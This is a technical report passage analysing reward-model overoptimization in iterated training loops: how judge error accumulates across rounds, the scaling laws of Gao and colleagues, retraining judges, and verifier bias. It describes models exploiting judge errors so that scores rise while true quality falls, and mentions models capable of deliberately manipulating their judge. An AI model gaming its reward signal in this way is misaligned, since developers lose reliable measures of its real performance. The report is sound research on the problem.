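| Rounds | Cumulative N | True value, normal error | True value, Laplace error | True value, Student-t error (three degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
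| 1 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.66 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2.30 | 1.41 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 3.45 | 1.41 | 0.06 |

After two rounds, a developer could hardly tell the three judges apart. After ten, the judge with normal error has produced a large and still growing gain, the one with Laplace error a fixed gain, and the one with Student-t error almost none. The judges' own average scores are in the opposite order, at 6.9 for normal error, 10.4 for Laplace error and about 82 for Student-t error.

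#### Normal error

Under normal error the true value keeps rising, but each round adds less, from 0.73 in the first round to about 0.20 in the tenth. The gain from a single round grows roughly with √(log N), so replacing N with N^t makes the gain grow roughly with the square root of t. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times as many rounds. The average error grows by the same amount as the true value, so after ten rounds the gap between score and true value is also 3.45.

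The large-K formula would give a much better result. Multiplying the probabilities by e^(tU) raises the average true value by t · Cov(V, U), which is 1 per round in this example, or 10 after ten rounds. The resulting model would be 100 nats from the base model. Since each round multiplies any probability by less than K, ten rounds with K = 4 can move the model at most 13.9 nats. Matching the formula for ten rounds would take at least 22,000 candidates per prompt in every round.

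#### Laplace error

With Laplace error, almost all of the gain in true value comes in the first four rounds. Each later round still raises the average score by about 0.98, but all of that increase is error. By the tenth round, the average output has a true value of 1.41 and an error of 9.0. In this model, the extra rounds don't make the outputs worse, but they waste computing power, and a developer who measured progress by the judge's score would report the growing error as progress.

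For this judge, the large-K formula works for one round but not for two. It needs the average of e^(tU) under the base model to be finite, and with Laplace error of scale b that holds only while t is below 1/b. Here b is 0.71, so the limit is 1.41. With a finite number of candidates the loop still continues, because no round can multiply an output's probability by more than K. The scores keep rising, and the true value still approaches the plateau of 1.41.

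#### Heavy-tailed error

Under Student-t error, the true value peaks at 1.32 in the third round and then falls. As the previous section explained, when true value is bounded, the remaining advantage over the base model eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). With three degrees of freedom, each round of best-of-4 then multiplies that advantage by 4^(−1/3), or about 0.63. True value is not bounded in the running example, but it falls at nearly the same rate between the fourth and fifth rounds, from 1.04 to 0.65, a factor of 0.62.

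For right-or-wrong answers with a base rate of 50% and the same kind of error at scale 1, the best N was 11, so the loop passes its peak during the second round. After ten rounds, only about 51% of the answers are right. Lighter tails slow the decline. With ten degrees of freedom, each round past the peak would eventually keep 87% of the remaining advantage, so a developer might run many rounds before noticing a loss.

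Whenever the error has a heavy upper tail, e^U has an infinite average, so the large-K formula doesn't apply even to the first round. A rating scale with a ceiling makes the average finite, but many of the outputs rated near the top can still be badly overrated.

#### Error that is wider on wrong answers

In the earlier example where scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, selection starts to favour wrong answers at a cumulative N of roughly 23. Dividing log 23 by log 4 turns this into 2.3 rounds of best-of-4. In general, the crossover comes after

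t* = (gap in means)² / (2 · (gap in standard deviations)² · log N) rounds.

If the model is right half the time at first, the share of right answers is 66% after one round and after two, 59% after three, 49% after four and 38% after five. After ten rounds it is under 2%. The loop ends far below where it started, even though this judge prefers the right answer in most ordinary right-wrong pairs. (These figures, too, are calculations from the composition rule.)

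Counting in rounds makes the crossover less sensitive to measurement error. When the gap in standard deviations falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the crossover N rises from about 7 to about 260, but the number of rounds rises only from 1.4 to 4.0. Even so, measuring a gap of 0.4 as 0.5 or 0.3 could lead a developer to stop after one round or after four.

#### Faults in a small share of outputs

Gui and colleagues also bound the effect of a fault that a test has missed. If two judges agree everywhere except in the top share δ of the ranking, the average true values of the outputs they pick from N draws differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the range of true values. With a fault in the top 0.1%, this bound is 0.4% after one round of best-of-4, 6% after three rounds and 64% after five.

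A fault in the top δ can therefore start to matter after about log(1/δ) / log N rounds. With best-of-4, this is 3.3 rounds for a fault in the top 1%, 5 for one in the top 0.1% and 10 for one in the top millionth. Drawing two outputs instead of four doubles the number of rounds, but each round selects less strongly, so the fault still appears at the same cumulative N.

### Why redrawn error is safer

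The calculations so far assume persistent error. If the error is instead redrawn and is independent of true value, it cannot lower the expected true value in any round, however heavy its tail. None of the papers discussed in this section states this for a training loop, but the proof is short.

Suppose each candidate's error comes from the same distribution and is independent of its true value and of the other errors. Let candidate A be at least as good as candidate B. If we swap their errors in any case where B wins, A scores at least as high as B did when it won, and B scores no higher than A did before, so A wins or at worst ties. The swapped errors are exactly as likely as the original ones, so A's chance of winning is at least as large as B's. Because this holds for every pair, the expected true value of the winner is at least the average true value of the candidates.

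In the next round the judge makes new errors, which are again independent of true value, so the same proof applies. The proof doesn't use the size of the errors, so it holds even for distributions without a finite mean.

If true value stays roughly normal throughout, the running example reaches a true value of about 3.8 after ten rounds with redrawn normal error of variance 1, slightly more than the 3.45 under persistent error. More importantly, the error doesn't build up, so if the judge rescored the final model's outputs, the average gap between score and true value would be zero.

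Persistent error has this protection only in the first round. An output with a low true value needs a large upward error to win, so true value and error are negatively correlated among the winners. With normal error, the correlation between V and X in the running example goes from 0 to −0.34 after one round and to about −0.9 after ten. The errors of A and B then no longer come from the same distribution, so the swap argument fails. The judge also becomes less informative about the outputs it has to compare, as the correlation between its score and the true value falls from 0.71 in the base model to 0.57 after one round and about 0.24 after ten.

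Under Student-t error, the same process eventually makes selection harmful, as in the fourth round of the table. The true value may then fall from its peak, but it cannot fall below its starting level, because by the composition rule the whole loop is a single best-of-N selection from the base model, where V and X were independent.

When a judge has both kinds of error, the redrawn error only makes selection on the persistent score U, which is V plus the persistent error, less strict. The soft choice in the model of Ferbach and colleagues has the same effect, because it is mathematically identical to adding fresh Gumbel noise to each score and picking the highest. This explains why they can prove, even without a ceiling on the score, that the average of e^U never falls between rounds. The swap argument applies to U in place of true value, so fresh noise cannot make selection favor lower U,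 but the argument gives no such guarantee for V.

Redrawn error can also favor poor answers if its spread depends on the output. A judge whose scores for poor answers vary widely can rank one of them first in a group of four more often than it should. This cannot happen with two candidates if the noise is symmetric around zero, because the better candidate then wins at least half the time, whatever the spreads.

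### A score that rises every round can hide a steady loss

Many loops check the new model as a whole and accept it only if its score has gone up. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that such a check gives no protection over several rounds, even if it measures the score perfectly. Their example uses a test with a time limit, where the true score counts the tasks a program eventually solves and the limited score counts only those it solves in time.

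The first program solves all 100 tasks, but each a little too late. Its true score is 100 and its limited score is 0. The next program solves one task immediately, fails another completely and still solves the other 98 too late. Its limited score rises to 1 and its true score falls to 99. Each later update makes the same trade. After 50 updates, both scores are 50.

The test correctly measures what it checks in every round, yet the true score falls each time. No program in the example tries to deceive the test, and none of the errors is random. The gap between the test score and the true score shrinks from 100 to 0, so the last program's test score is accurate. A developer who watched only that gap would conclude that the test was getting better.

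The judge's error here is strongly negatively correlated with true value, because the test underrates exactly those programs that solve the most tasks. The independence assumption rules this out. Moser and colleagues built the example by hand as a worst case, so it can't show how often real updates sacrifice abilities that a test doesn't measure. They suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget, which would reveal the loss in this example. They leave open how fast the loss could grow if the updates adapted to the schedule of these longer evaluations.

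### What exact retraining leaves out

The composition rule and the results of Ferbach and colleagues rest on three idealised assumptions: the model can represent any distribution, training uses unlimited samples, and every output is one the base model could have written. Falahati and colleagues make the same assumption about retraining and call their update idealised. The effects described below follow from simple arithmetic, not from experiments.

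Limited capacity and incomplete training usually make a round weaker than it should be. If each round of best-of-4 only moves the model as far as best-of-2 would, ten rounds have a cumulative N of 1,024 instead of 1,048,576. In the running example, this lowers the true value from 3.45 to 2.30 under normal error, but raises it from 0.06 to 0.65 under Student-t error because the loop has not gone as far past its peak. Poor training can therefore protect a developer from a bad judge, and better training later can remove that protection even if the judge stays the same.

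A limited number of samples caps the cumulative N. Suppose the developer draws 4,000 outputs for one prompt in groups of four, and the second model reproduces the 1,000 winners exactly. Later rounds can only produce those winners, so the loop can never select more strictly than best-of-4,000, which it reaches after about six rounds. An overrated output that the base model writes once in 100,000 tries has only a 4% chance of being among the 4,000. It therefore takes over about 4% of prompts, whereas with unlimited samples it would have taken over nearly every prompt by the tenth round.

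Most developers draw far fewer outputs per prompt. With just four, a model that memorised the winner would write the same answer four times in the second round, so the judge would have no different answers to choose between. Further progress in a real loop therefore has to come from what the model learns across prompts. The 4% figure could also be far too low, because if the same trick fools the judge on many prompts, a model that learns it from a few winners may use it on all of them.

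Learning across prompts can also produce new outputs. A model trained on the longest of its answers may start to write longer ones than the base model did, and the composition rule then no longer limits how far the loop can go. In an extreme case, each new model would have the same spread of true values and errors as the base model, centred on the averages of the previous winners. Every round would then add as much as the first, for a total after ten rounds of 7.3 under normal error, 7.5 under Laplace error and 8.0 under Student-t error.

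In that case the plateau and the return to the starting level disappear, because the loop never searches deep into the tail of any one model's outputs. The average error still rises with every round. The calculation also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new outputs as on the base model's, although nobody has tested the judge on them.

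## When selection moves the model beyond the range where the judge was tested

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers that a single model wrote. Each round of selection moves the next model towards high-scoring answers that were rare in those comparisons or missing from them. Extremal error enters the training loop here, because the judge still scores these answers even though nothing in its training ensures that the scores track their true value.

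### A straight line fitted to a curve

In a made-up case, the true value of an answer depends only on its length. The value is V = z − 0.15z², where z is the length in standard deviations from the base model's average and is normally distributed for that model. Value rises with length up to z = 3.3 and falls beyond that. The judge can only learn a straight line. With unlimited data from the base model, the best line is U = z − 0.15, and its scores correlate with true value at 0.98. Only about one in 2,300 of the base model's answers lies past the turning point.

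If retraining is exact, selection can only favor lengths that the base model already produces. With best-of-4, true value peaks after about five rounds at 1.80 above the base model's average and is still 1.45 above it after ten. If each model instead learns to write longer answers and varies around its new average length as much as the base model did, the average length grows by about one standard deviation per round. True value then peaks after three rounds, drops below the base model's average in the seventh and is 5.6 below it after ten, while the judge's average score rises in every round.

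More data of the same kind would not help this judge, because it is already the best straight-line fit to the base model's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that a judge that cannot represent human preferences exactly can at best be the closest fit to them on the outputs it learned from. The closest fit on a later model's outputs is usually a different judge, so training can miss the best model even with unlimited comparisons and training steps.

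Some evidence suggests that this mismatch matters in practice. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) kept adapting a judge to the current model's answers during training. The model learned faster than with a fixed judge and did better on the true reward.

### The experiment behind the overoptimization laws

Gao and colleagues measured how far selection can go before the gold score falls. Their gold judge compared 100,000 pairs of answers written by a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained the small judges on the rest. The gold judge was much larger than most of the judges under test. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are presumably too complex for any network of limited size to capture,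 so the stand-in for people should also be hard to copy.

One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a judge with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about tornadoes. The judge gave it 0.90, far above the sponge's 0.23, but the answer's gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for a single question are erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in the average over many questions.

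Gao and colleagues describe that average with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The gold score is then

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the judge and the training method. The α term is the gain that remains after regressional error, and the β term bends the curve downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal error.

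Under the best-of-N law, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning law, it returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. This law can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Both laws imply that the gold score falls without limit if selection continues forever.

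The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N law from data with N up to 1,000, before they ran the experiment with 60,000 outputs. The law predicted the results of that experiment well. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the small judge's own scores, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer the gold score from them.

β fell smoothly as judges got larger. Training on more comparisons also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers instead, selection raised the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The safe distance therefore seems to depend more on the judge than on the size of the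 model it scores, though the researchers tried only two model sizes.

### From KL divergence to rounds

With an unchanged judge and exact retraining, t rounds amount to one selection with a cumulative N of N^t. The KL divergence after t rounds is therefore

KL = ln(N^t) − 1 + N^(−t).

Suppose the gold score peaks after three rounds of best-of-4, at 3.17 nats. The best-of-N law then fixes the rest of the curve:

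| Rounds | Cumulative N | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 70% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 100% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 96% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 87% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 73% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 39% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 12.86 | −3% |

The gold score is back at its starting level after about ten rounds. It changes little near the peak, so a developer who stops one round late loses only 4% of the peak gain. Each further round lowers the score by more than the one before, and the tenth alone removes 21% of the peak gain. In general, under best-of-N selection, a score that peaks after t rounds returns to its starting level after roughly 4t − 3/ln N rounds, which is 4t − 2.2 for best-of-4.

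Reinforcement learning needs a different conversion. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows in proportion to the steps. If every round adds the same distance, a model whose quality peaks after three rounds returns to its starting quality after about eight.

### The formula for iterated training

Gao and colleagues also work out what happens if the developer splits a reinforcement learning run into k equal parts and trains a new judge on fresh human feedback before each part. Each part covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The k parts together give

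d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is βd log k more than a single run over the same distance with one judge. The formula assumes that α and β are the same in every part and that the distances d add up. New judges reduce only the loss from the β term, so the loss from regressional error stays the same.

The formula does not apply to a loop that keeps the same judge, because the second round continues along the first round's curve and passes the same peak. The second assumption also does not fit repeated best-of-N, where each round adds about ln N to the KL divergence and d grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The formula also fails when k is large, since it implies that the gain grows without limit as the parts get shorter. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that k has a limit but do not know what it is.

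If both assumptions held, equal parts would bring equal gains. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four iterations with retrained judges. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each iteration, which suggests that β is not constant. For most methods, the gains became smaller after the third iteration. Their experiment is not a clean test of the formula, because some variants restarted each iteration from the original model, so the distances did not accumulate.

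### Why the true value falls when the scores look light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in open reward models. For example, a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. When the error is light-tailed, selection can lower the true value only if the error depends on that value, so they think this dependence explains the falling gold scores.

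Answers with a large upward error may have features that the judge rewards and people dislike, so selecting for the error also selects for those features. In the length example, length determines both the error and the true value, so the largest errors fall on answers that are far too long. The error is 0.15(z² − 1), which averages zero over the base model's outputs but reaches 2.25 at z = 4 and 7.2 at z = 7. The judge would still pass any test for heavy tails, because its scores are exactly normal.

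A judge can also cause harm by ignoring some of the features that people value. Gao and colleagues cite theoretical work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on scores that omit such features. Under certain conditions, optimizing one of these scores leads to an unlimited loss of true value, whatever the optimization method. If an answer has limited space, for instance, giving more of it to the features the judge counts leaves less for the others.

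A developer with a gold judge could partly tell dependence from heavy-tailed error, which Kwa and colleagues do not rule out. Independent error cannot push the true value below its starting level, however heavy its tail, so a clear fall below that level would point to dependence. Under independent heavy-tailed error, the losses per round also eventually shrink as the true value approaches its starting level, whereas under the best-of-N law they keep growing. That law fits well up to 60,000 outputs, which is some evidence for dependence, but only from judges that were well past their peak by then.

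### The laws since 2022

Later studies have extended the laws in two directions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. One is direct preference optimization, which Yuan and colleagues used in their self-rewarding loop. Rafailov's group trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using seven strengths of KL penalty. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

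Performance again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, so the models were exploiting more than length.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning law to these results, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But the best-of-N law, which is a quadratic curve in d, did about as well. Their data therefore don't show whether performance returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak or at 7.4 times.

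They also explain how a model can leave the tested range when no judge scores its new outputs. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. Direct preference optimization gives the same loss to a model that splits evenly between those two answers and to a model that always writes the third, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible answers, so they leave many more unjudged answers that a model could shift toward. In a loop that trains on preference pairs, the training method can therefore add its own extremal error, even if the judge ranked every pair correctly.

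The second extension concerns how much data the judge is trained on, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and smaller judges with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the smaller judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of N outputs, with N up to 8,192. For each smaller judge, they recorded the largest gain in the gold judge's score at any N.

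According to their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, the number of comparisons limits the gain. In the experiments, √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, depending on the judge. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest judge, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

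The theory also gives a rough estimate of how many more comparisons each extra round requires. A round of best-of-4 adds about 1.39 nats, and e^1.39 is about 4, so each extra round needs about four times as many comparisons by the paper's upper bound on the gain. It needs about sixteen times as many by the lower bound, which comes from a construction that compares every pair in a set of answers. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support between five and ten rounds, and 600 would support three to five. Real comparisons carry over less well from one prompt to another, so the true numbers of rounds should be lower.

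Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak and did not re-estimate α and β. Their formula therefore helps decide how much data a judge needs, but it does not give the rate of decline for a loop that has gone past the peak. They also did not train a model on the selected outputs, though they list doing so as a next step.

### Extending a one-round law to the tenth round

The largest experiment by Gao and colleagues, with 60,000 outputs, corresponds to about eight rounds of best-of-4, and the largest by Aouad and colleagues corresponds to six and a half. A forecast for the tenth round lies outside both ranges, even if retraining is exact.

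Early measurements also give only a rough estimate of where the peak is. In the table above, suppose a developer measures the gold gain exactly after one round, but the measurement after two rounds is off by 5% of the peak gain. Solving the best-of-N law for α and β then puts the peak between 2.4 and 4.1 rounds, and the point where the gain falls back to zero between 7.6 and 14 rounds. The ranges are wide because the forecast depends on how much the curve bends, and the curve is nearly straight over the first two rounds.

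The constants may also change as the models become more capable. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating, because the laws might not hold at all for a model capable enough to manipulate its judge deliberately. The gold judge may also make the forecast too optimistic. It and the small judges were all reward models built on GPT-3, and errors they share would not lower the gold score.

Testing the judge on the base model's outputs, however accurately, can't show how it scores outputs that only later models write. In the length example, the judge's favorite of 60,000 base-model answers is on average 4.3 standard deviations above the base model's mean length, and its true value is 1.7, just below the peak of 1.8. A developer would conclude from this that the judge is safe for eight rounds. But if each new model learns to write longer answers, the average answer is 5.1 standard deviations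 above that mean after five rounds, and after seven its true value is below where it started.

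## Adding up the rounds when the judge is replaced or retrained

A developer can respond to this problem by retraining the judge on the current model's outputs or replacing it with a newer one. Whether this helps depends mainly on whether the labels in the new judge's training data come from people (or a gold judge), the previous judge, or the model in training.

### A simple recursion for the judge's error

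Suppose a judge overrates answers with a confident tone by some number of points. As an illustration, assume that each new judge inherits part of this error and adds some of its own:

new error = ρ · old error + fresh error.

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the old error that the new judge keeps. Assume also that fresh errors average zero, have variance σ² and are independent from one judge to the next, and that the first judge's error is all fresh. The error of the t-th judge then has variance

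σ² · (1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ^(2(t−1))).

If ρ is below 1, the variance settles at σ²/(1 − ρ²). If ρ is exactly 1, the variance equals tσ², so it grows at a steady rate. If ρ is above 1, it grows exponentially. The table gives the variance in units of σ².

| Judge | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5th | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.6 |
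| 10th | 1.3 | 4.6 | 10 | 27.3 |
| Limit | 1.3 | 5.3 | none | none |

The recursion describes only the judge's error. An unchanged judge has ρ = 1 and no fresh error, so its error stays the same, but the outputs still accumulate that error because every round selects for it again. At ρ = 0, the new judge's errors are unrelated to the old judge's. If they are also independent of true value, they act like redrawn error, and selection cannot lower the expected true value.

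Outside labels lower ρ. Suppose people who don't share the error supply a fraction w of the new judge's labels, and the previous judge supplies the rest. If the new judge learns the average of its labels, ρ is 1 − w, which is 0.9 with 10% outside labels and 0.5 with 50%.

Copied labels keep ρ near 1, and selection can push it higher. As the running example showed, a judge becomes less informative about the outputs it has already selected, so its labels on those outputs pass relatively more error to the next judge. If selection magnifies the copied error by a factor a, then ρ = a(1 − w), and the developer needs w, the share of outside labels, to be above 1 − 1/a to keep ρ below 1. For a = 1.2, the threshold is about 17%.

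People have biases too. If they overrate a confident tone by h points, the judge's average error in this model settles at wh/(1 − ρ). Without magnification this equals h, so the judge ends up with the same bias as the people, whatever error it started with. With a = 1.2 and 20% outside labels, however, ρ is 0.96 and the judge's bias settles at 5h, so the error is still bounded but too large for the bound to be of much use.

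Nobody has measured ρ for a series of real judges, so these numbers only show how the outcome depends on the source of the labels.

### When people or a gold judge label every round

Fresh labels can help even a judge that is too simple to represent the true value. In the earlier length example, the judge can only learn a straight line, although true value falls once answers get too long. If the developer retrains the judge before each round on exactly labelled outputs of the current model, the best line slopes upwards while most answers are too short, so selection makes them longer. Once they are too long, the best line slopes downwards and selection shortens them.

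If each model varies around its new average as much as the base model did, the average length eventually alternates between 3.1 and 4.1 standard deviations above the base model's average. From the third round on, true value stays about 1.6 above its starting level. With the unchanged judge, it was 5.6 below that level after ten rounds.

#### Four iterations with gold labels

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining on real but small language models. They trained a 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia series to follow instructions. The judges were Pythia reward models with 70 million parameters or, in some runs, 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge.

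In each of four iterations, the current model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold judge marked the better one. The researchers trained a new judge on these comparisons, always starting from the same initial network, and then trained the model against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Every 300 steps, they scored the model's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both judges. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

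With the first judge, the gold score collapsed once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it fell below zero. By the fourth iteration, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances in the variants that restarted the model each time. The gap between the two judges' scores also narrowed from one iteration to the next. (These distances are not comparable with those for best-of-N selection.)

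The best results came from training each new judge on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth iteration, that judge had seen four times as many comparisons as the first, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. But judges trained on only 1,000 comparisons, either the latest ones or a sample from all iterations, also did much better than the first judge. Labels on the current model's outputs therefore help even when the training set doesn't grow.

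Most methods gained little after the third iteration, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant. Comparing the full distributions of both judges' rescaled scores showed more of the problem than the averages did. In every iteration, the mismatch between the distributions shrank at first, then grew as the model moved far from its starting point. This happened fastest in the first iteration.

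With the smaller judges, combining judges from different iterations worked less well than using the accumulated data. Averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the latest judge alone. With the larger judges, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the best method by the fourth iteration.

#### Where each new model starts

The best variants restarted the model from its original state in every iteration, so only the judge improved from round to round, and each final model had gone through a single run of reinforcement learning. In the loop this report covers, however, each model continues from the last.

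Wolf and colleagues also tried using sampled comparisons without restarting the model, and this gave the worst results. The model overoptimized in the second iteration and never recovered, with an average gold score that did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A variant that used the same kind of comparisons but restarted the model improved every time. The researchers attribute the difference to falling entropy, meaning that after long training the model's answers varied too little for further training to change them much.

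As a compromise, each model was started partway between the previous iteration's starting point and its final state. Performance improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover, and the results remained worse than those from a full restart. Training with a better judge therefore does not necessarily repair the damage from training with a worse one.

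These were favourable conditions for retraining. The gold judge labelled fresh outputs in every round, made no random mistakes by the experiment's standard, and also measured success. Human labels would be noisier and might share a bias that more labelling would not remove. People's preferences may also change with the outputs they see, whereas the gold judge's standard was fixed. However, the model and the judges were tiny, and larger judges did better, so the plateau after three iterations may come later for current systems.

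*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives some idea of how large the remaining gap can be in production. It describes chat models for social apps that were repeatedly improved using human feedback, retrained reward models and live tests on users. The reward models predicted that new versions would beat their predecessors in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, but human evaluators preferred them in only 50.2% to 52.5%, so most of the predicted advantage did not appear. One version, V12, got worse because reinforcement learning had overfitted the reward model. The live tests measured engagement rather than the quality of the answers.

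#### Fresh labels that do not correct the judge

A judge retrained with correct labels may also keep changing from round to round. Wolf and colleagues call a judge stable if training a model against it, and then retraining the judge on that model's outputs, produces the same judge. They cite a theorem under which repeated retraining approaches a single stable judge at a constant rate, which corresponds to ρ below 1.

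The theorem requires that a small change in the judge cause only a small change in the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, and so does the length example. When the slope of the judge's line changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, selection reverses direction completely, so the judge never settles.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe a worse outcome in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They assume that the developer retrains the judge almost to convergence between updates of the model, and that the judge has a single best fit to the model's outputs. In their theory, the judge's training labels can come directly from the true value. The model's outputs earn a score now and also determine what the next judge learns, but ordinary training takes only the score into account.

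The full objective for an output is therefore

judge's score + effect of training on this output on the judge's later scores.

If the judge minimises squared error, the second term is the difference between the true value and the judge's score (true value minus score), multiplied by a factor for how much the output influences the judge. Where that factor is positive, an overrated output loses part of its reward because its true label would lower the judge's later scores. Ordinary training leaves out this correction and keeps exploiting overrated outputs. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse: retraining on exploitative outputs reinforces the errors that the model exploits. In their tests with small neural networks, this was particularly likely when the judge lacked the capacity to represent the true value.

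The length example shows that limited capacity alone does not always lead to collapse. Correct labels can also fail if selection has made every answer flattering, because a comparison between two equally flattering answers can't teach the judge that flattery is a fault. Older comparisons still contain answers that don't flatter, which may be another reason keeping all the data worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

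### When the previous judge supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may use the old judge to label the new judge's training data. More generally, an older model may judge a newer one, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes as a natural way for AI development to proceed. In its baseline experiment, a weaker model judged a stronger one's solutions. The reward rose during training, but the solutions became less accurate and the judge's verdicts correlated less with the correct labels. A new judge trained on verdicts from late in training would therefore learn from the old judge when it was least reliable.

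If every new judge copied the last one perfectly, the loop would behave as if it had a single fixed judge. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out where such a loop ends when the judge is biased. The paper studies linear regression, where the model estimates coefficients from a small sample of real data, generates synthetic data from its estimate, and re-estimates the coefficients from only the synthetic data that the judge accepts. The judge, which the paper calls a verifier, can only accept or reject each data point, and it accepts those close enough to the predictions of its own preferred coefficients.

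#### The loop ends at the judge's own estimate

In the simplest version, the model estimates a single average. Suppose the true average is 10, the model's initial estimate is also 10, and its outputs vary around the estimate with a standard deviation of 2. The verifier accepts everything between 8 and 14. The lower limit cuts off more outputs than the upper one, so the accepted outputs average 10.46. With a large sample, the next two rounds give 10.70 and 10.84, and the estimate approaches 11, the midpoint of the accepted range. The estimate moves away from the true average even though the verifier would always accept an output of exactly 10.

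Yi and colleagues prove the same for regression. The expected squared distance between the model's coefficients and the verifier's preferred ones shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted data points per round grows without limit, the distance goes to zero. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same coefficients. (Their ρ measures how fast the model approaches the verifier, while ρ in this report measures how much error a new judge inherits.)

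The final error therefore equals the verifier's bias, however good the starting model was. The loop improves the model only if that bias is smaller than the model's initial error. If the verifier is unbiased, the estimate converges to the truth. If it is mildly biased, early rounds often help because filtering removes random error, but the gains later level off or reverse. If it is strongly biased, the model gets worse. A developer who sees improvement in the first few rounds cannot tell from it whether the model will end up better or worse than it started.

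The researchers ran a simulated regression for 60 rounds with a biased verifier, and the estimate moved to the verifier's coefficients, as predicted. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its outputs that a verifier rated most realistic. The best model scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With verifiers trained on less real data, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. In a test with news summaries, quality rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds, but the filter compared each summary with a human-written reference, so the test is weak evidence about a biased judge.

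#### What the fixed judge leaves out

The bounded result depends on a verifier that rejects outputs both above and below an accepted range. Yi and colleagues show that if the range has only one limit, the estimate drifts without bound. Best-of-N selection is closer to this one-sided case because it never rejects an output for scoring too high, so a developer who uses it shouldn't count on the model's bias settling at a moderate level.

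A second problem is that imperfect copying gives each new judge a slightly different end point. In the example with the average, suppose every copy shifts the midpoint by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. After ten copies, the midpoint is typically about 0.95 away from where it started, and the model follows it with a short delay. This is the recursion at ρ = 1, where the variance grows with every judge.

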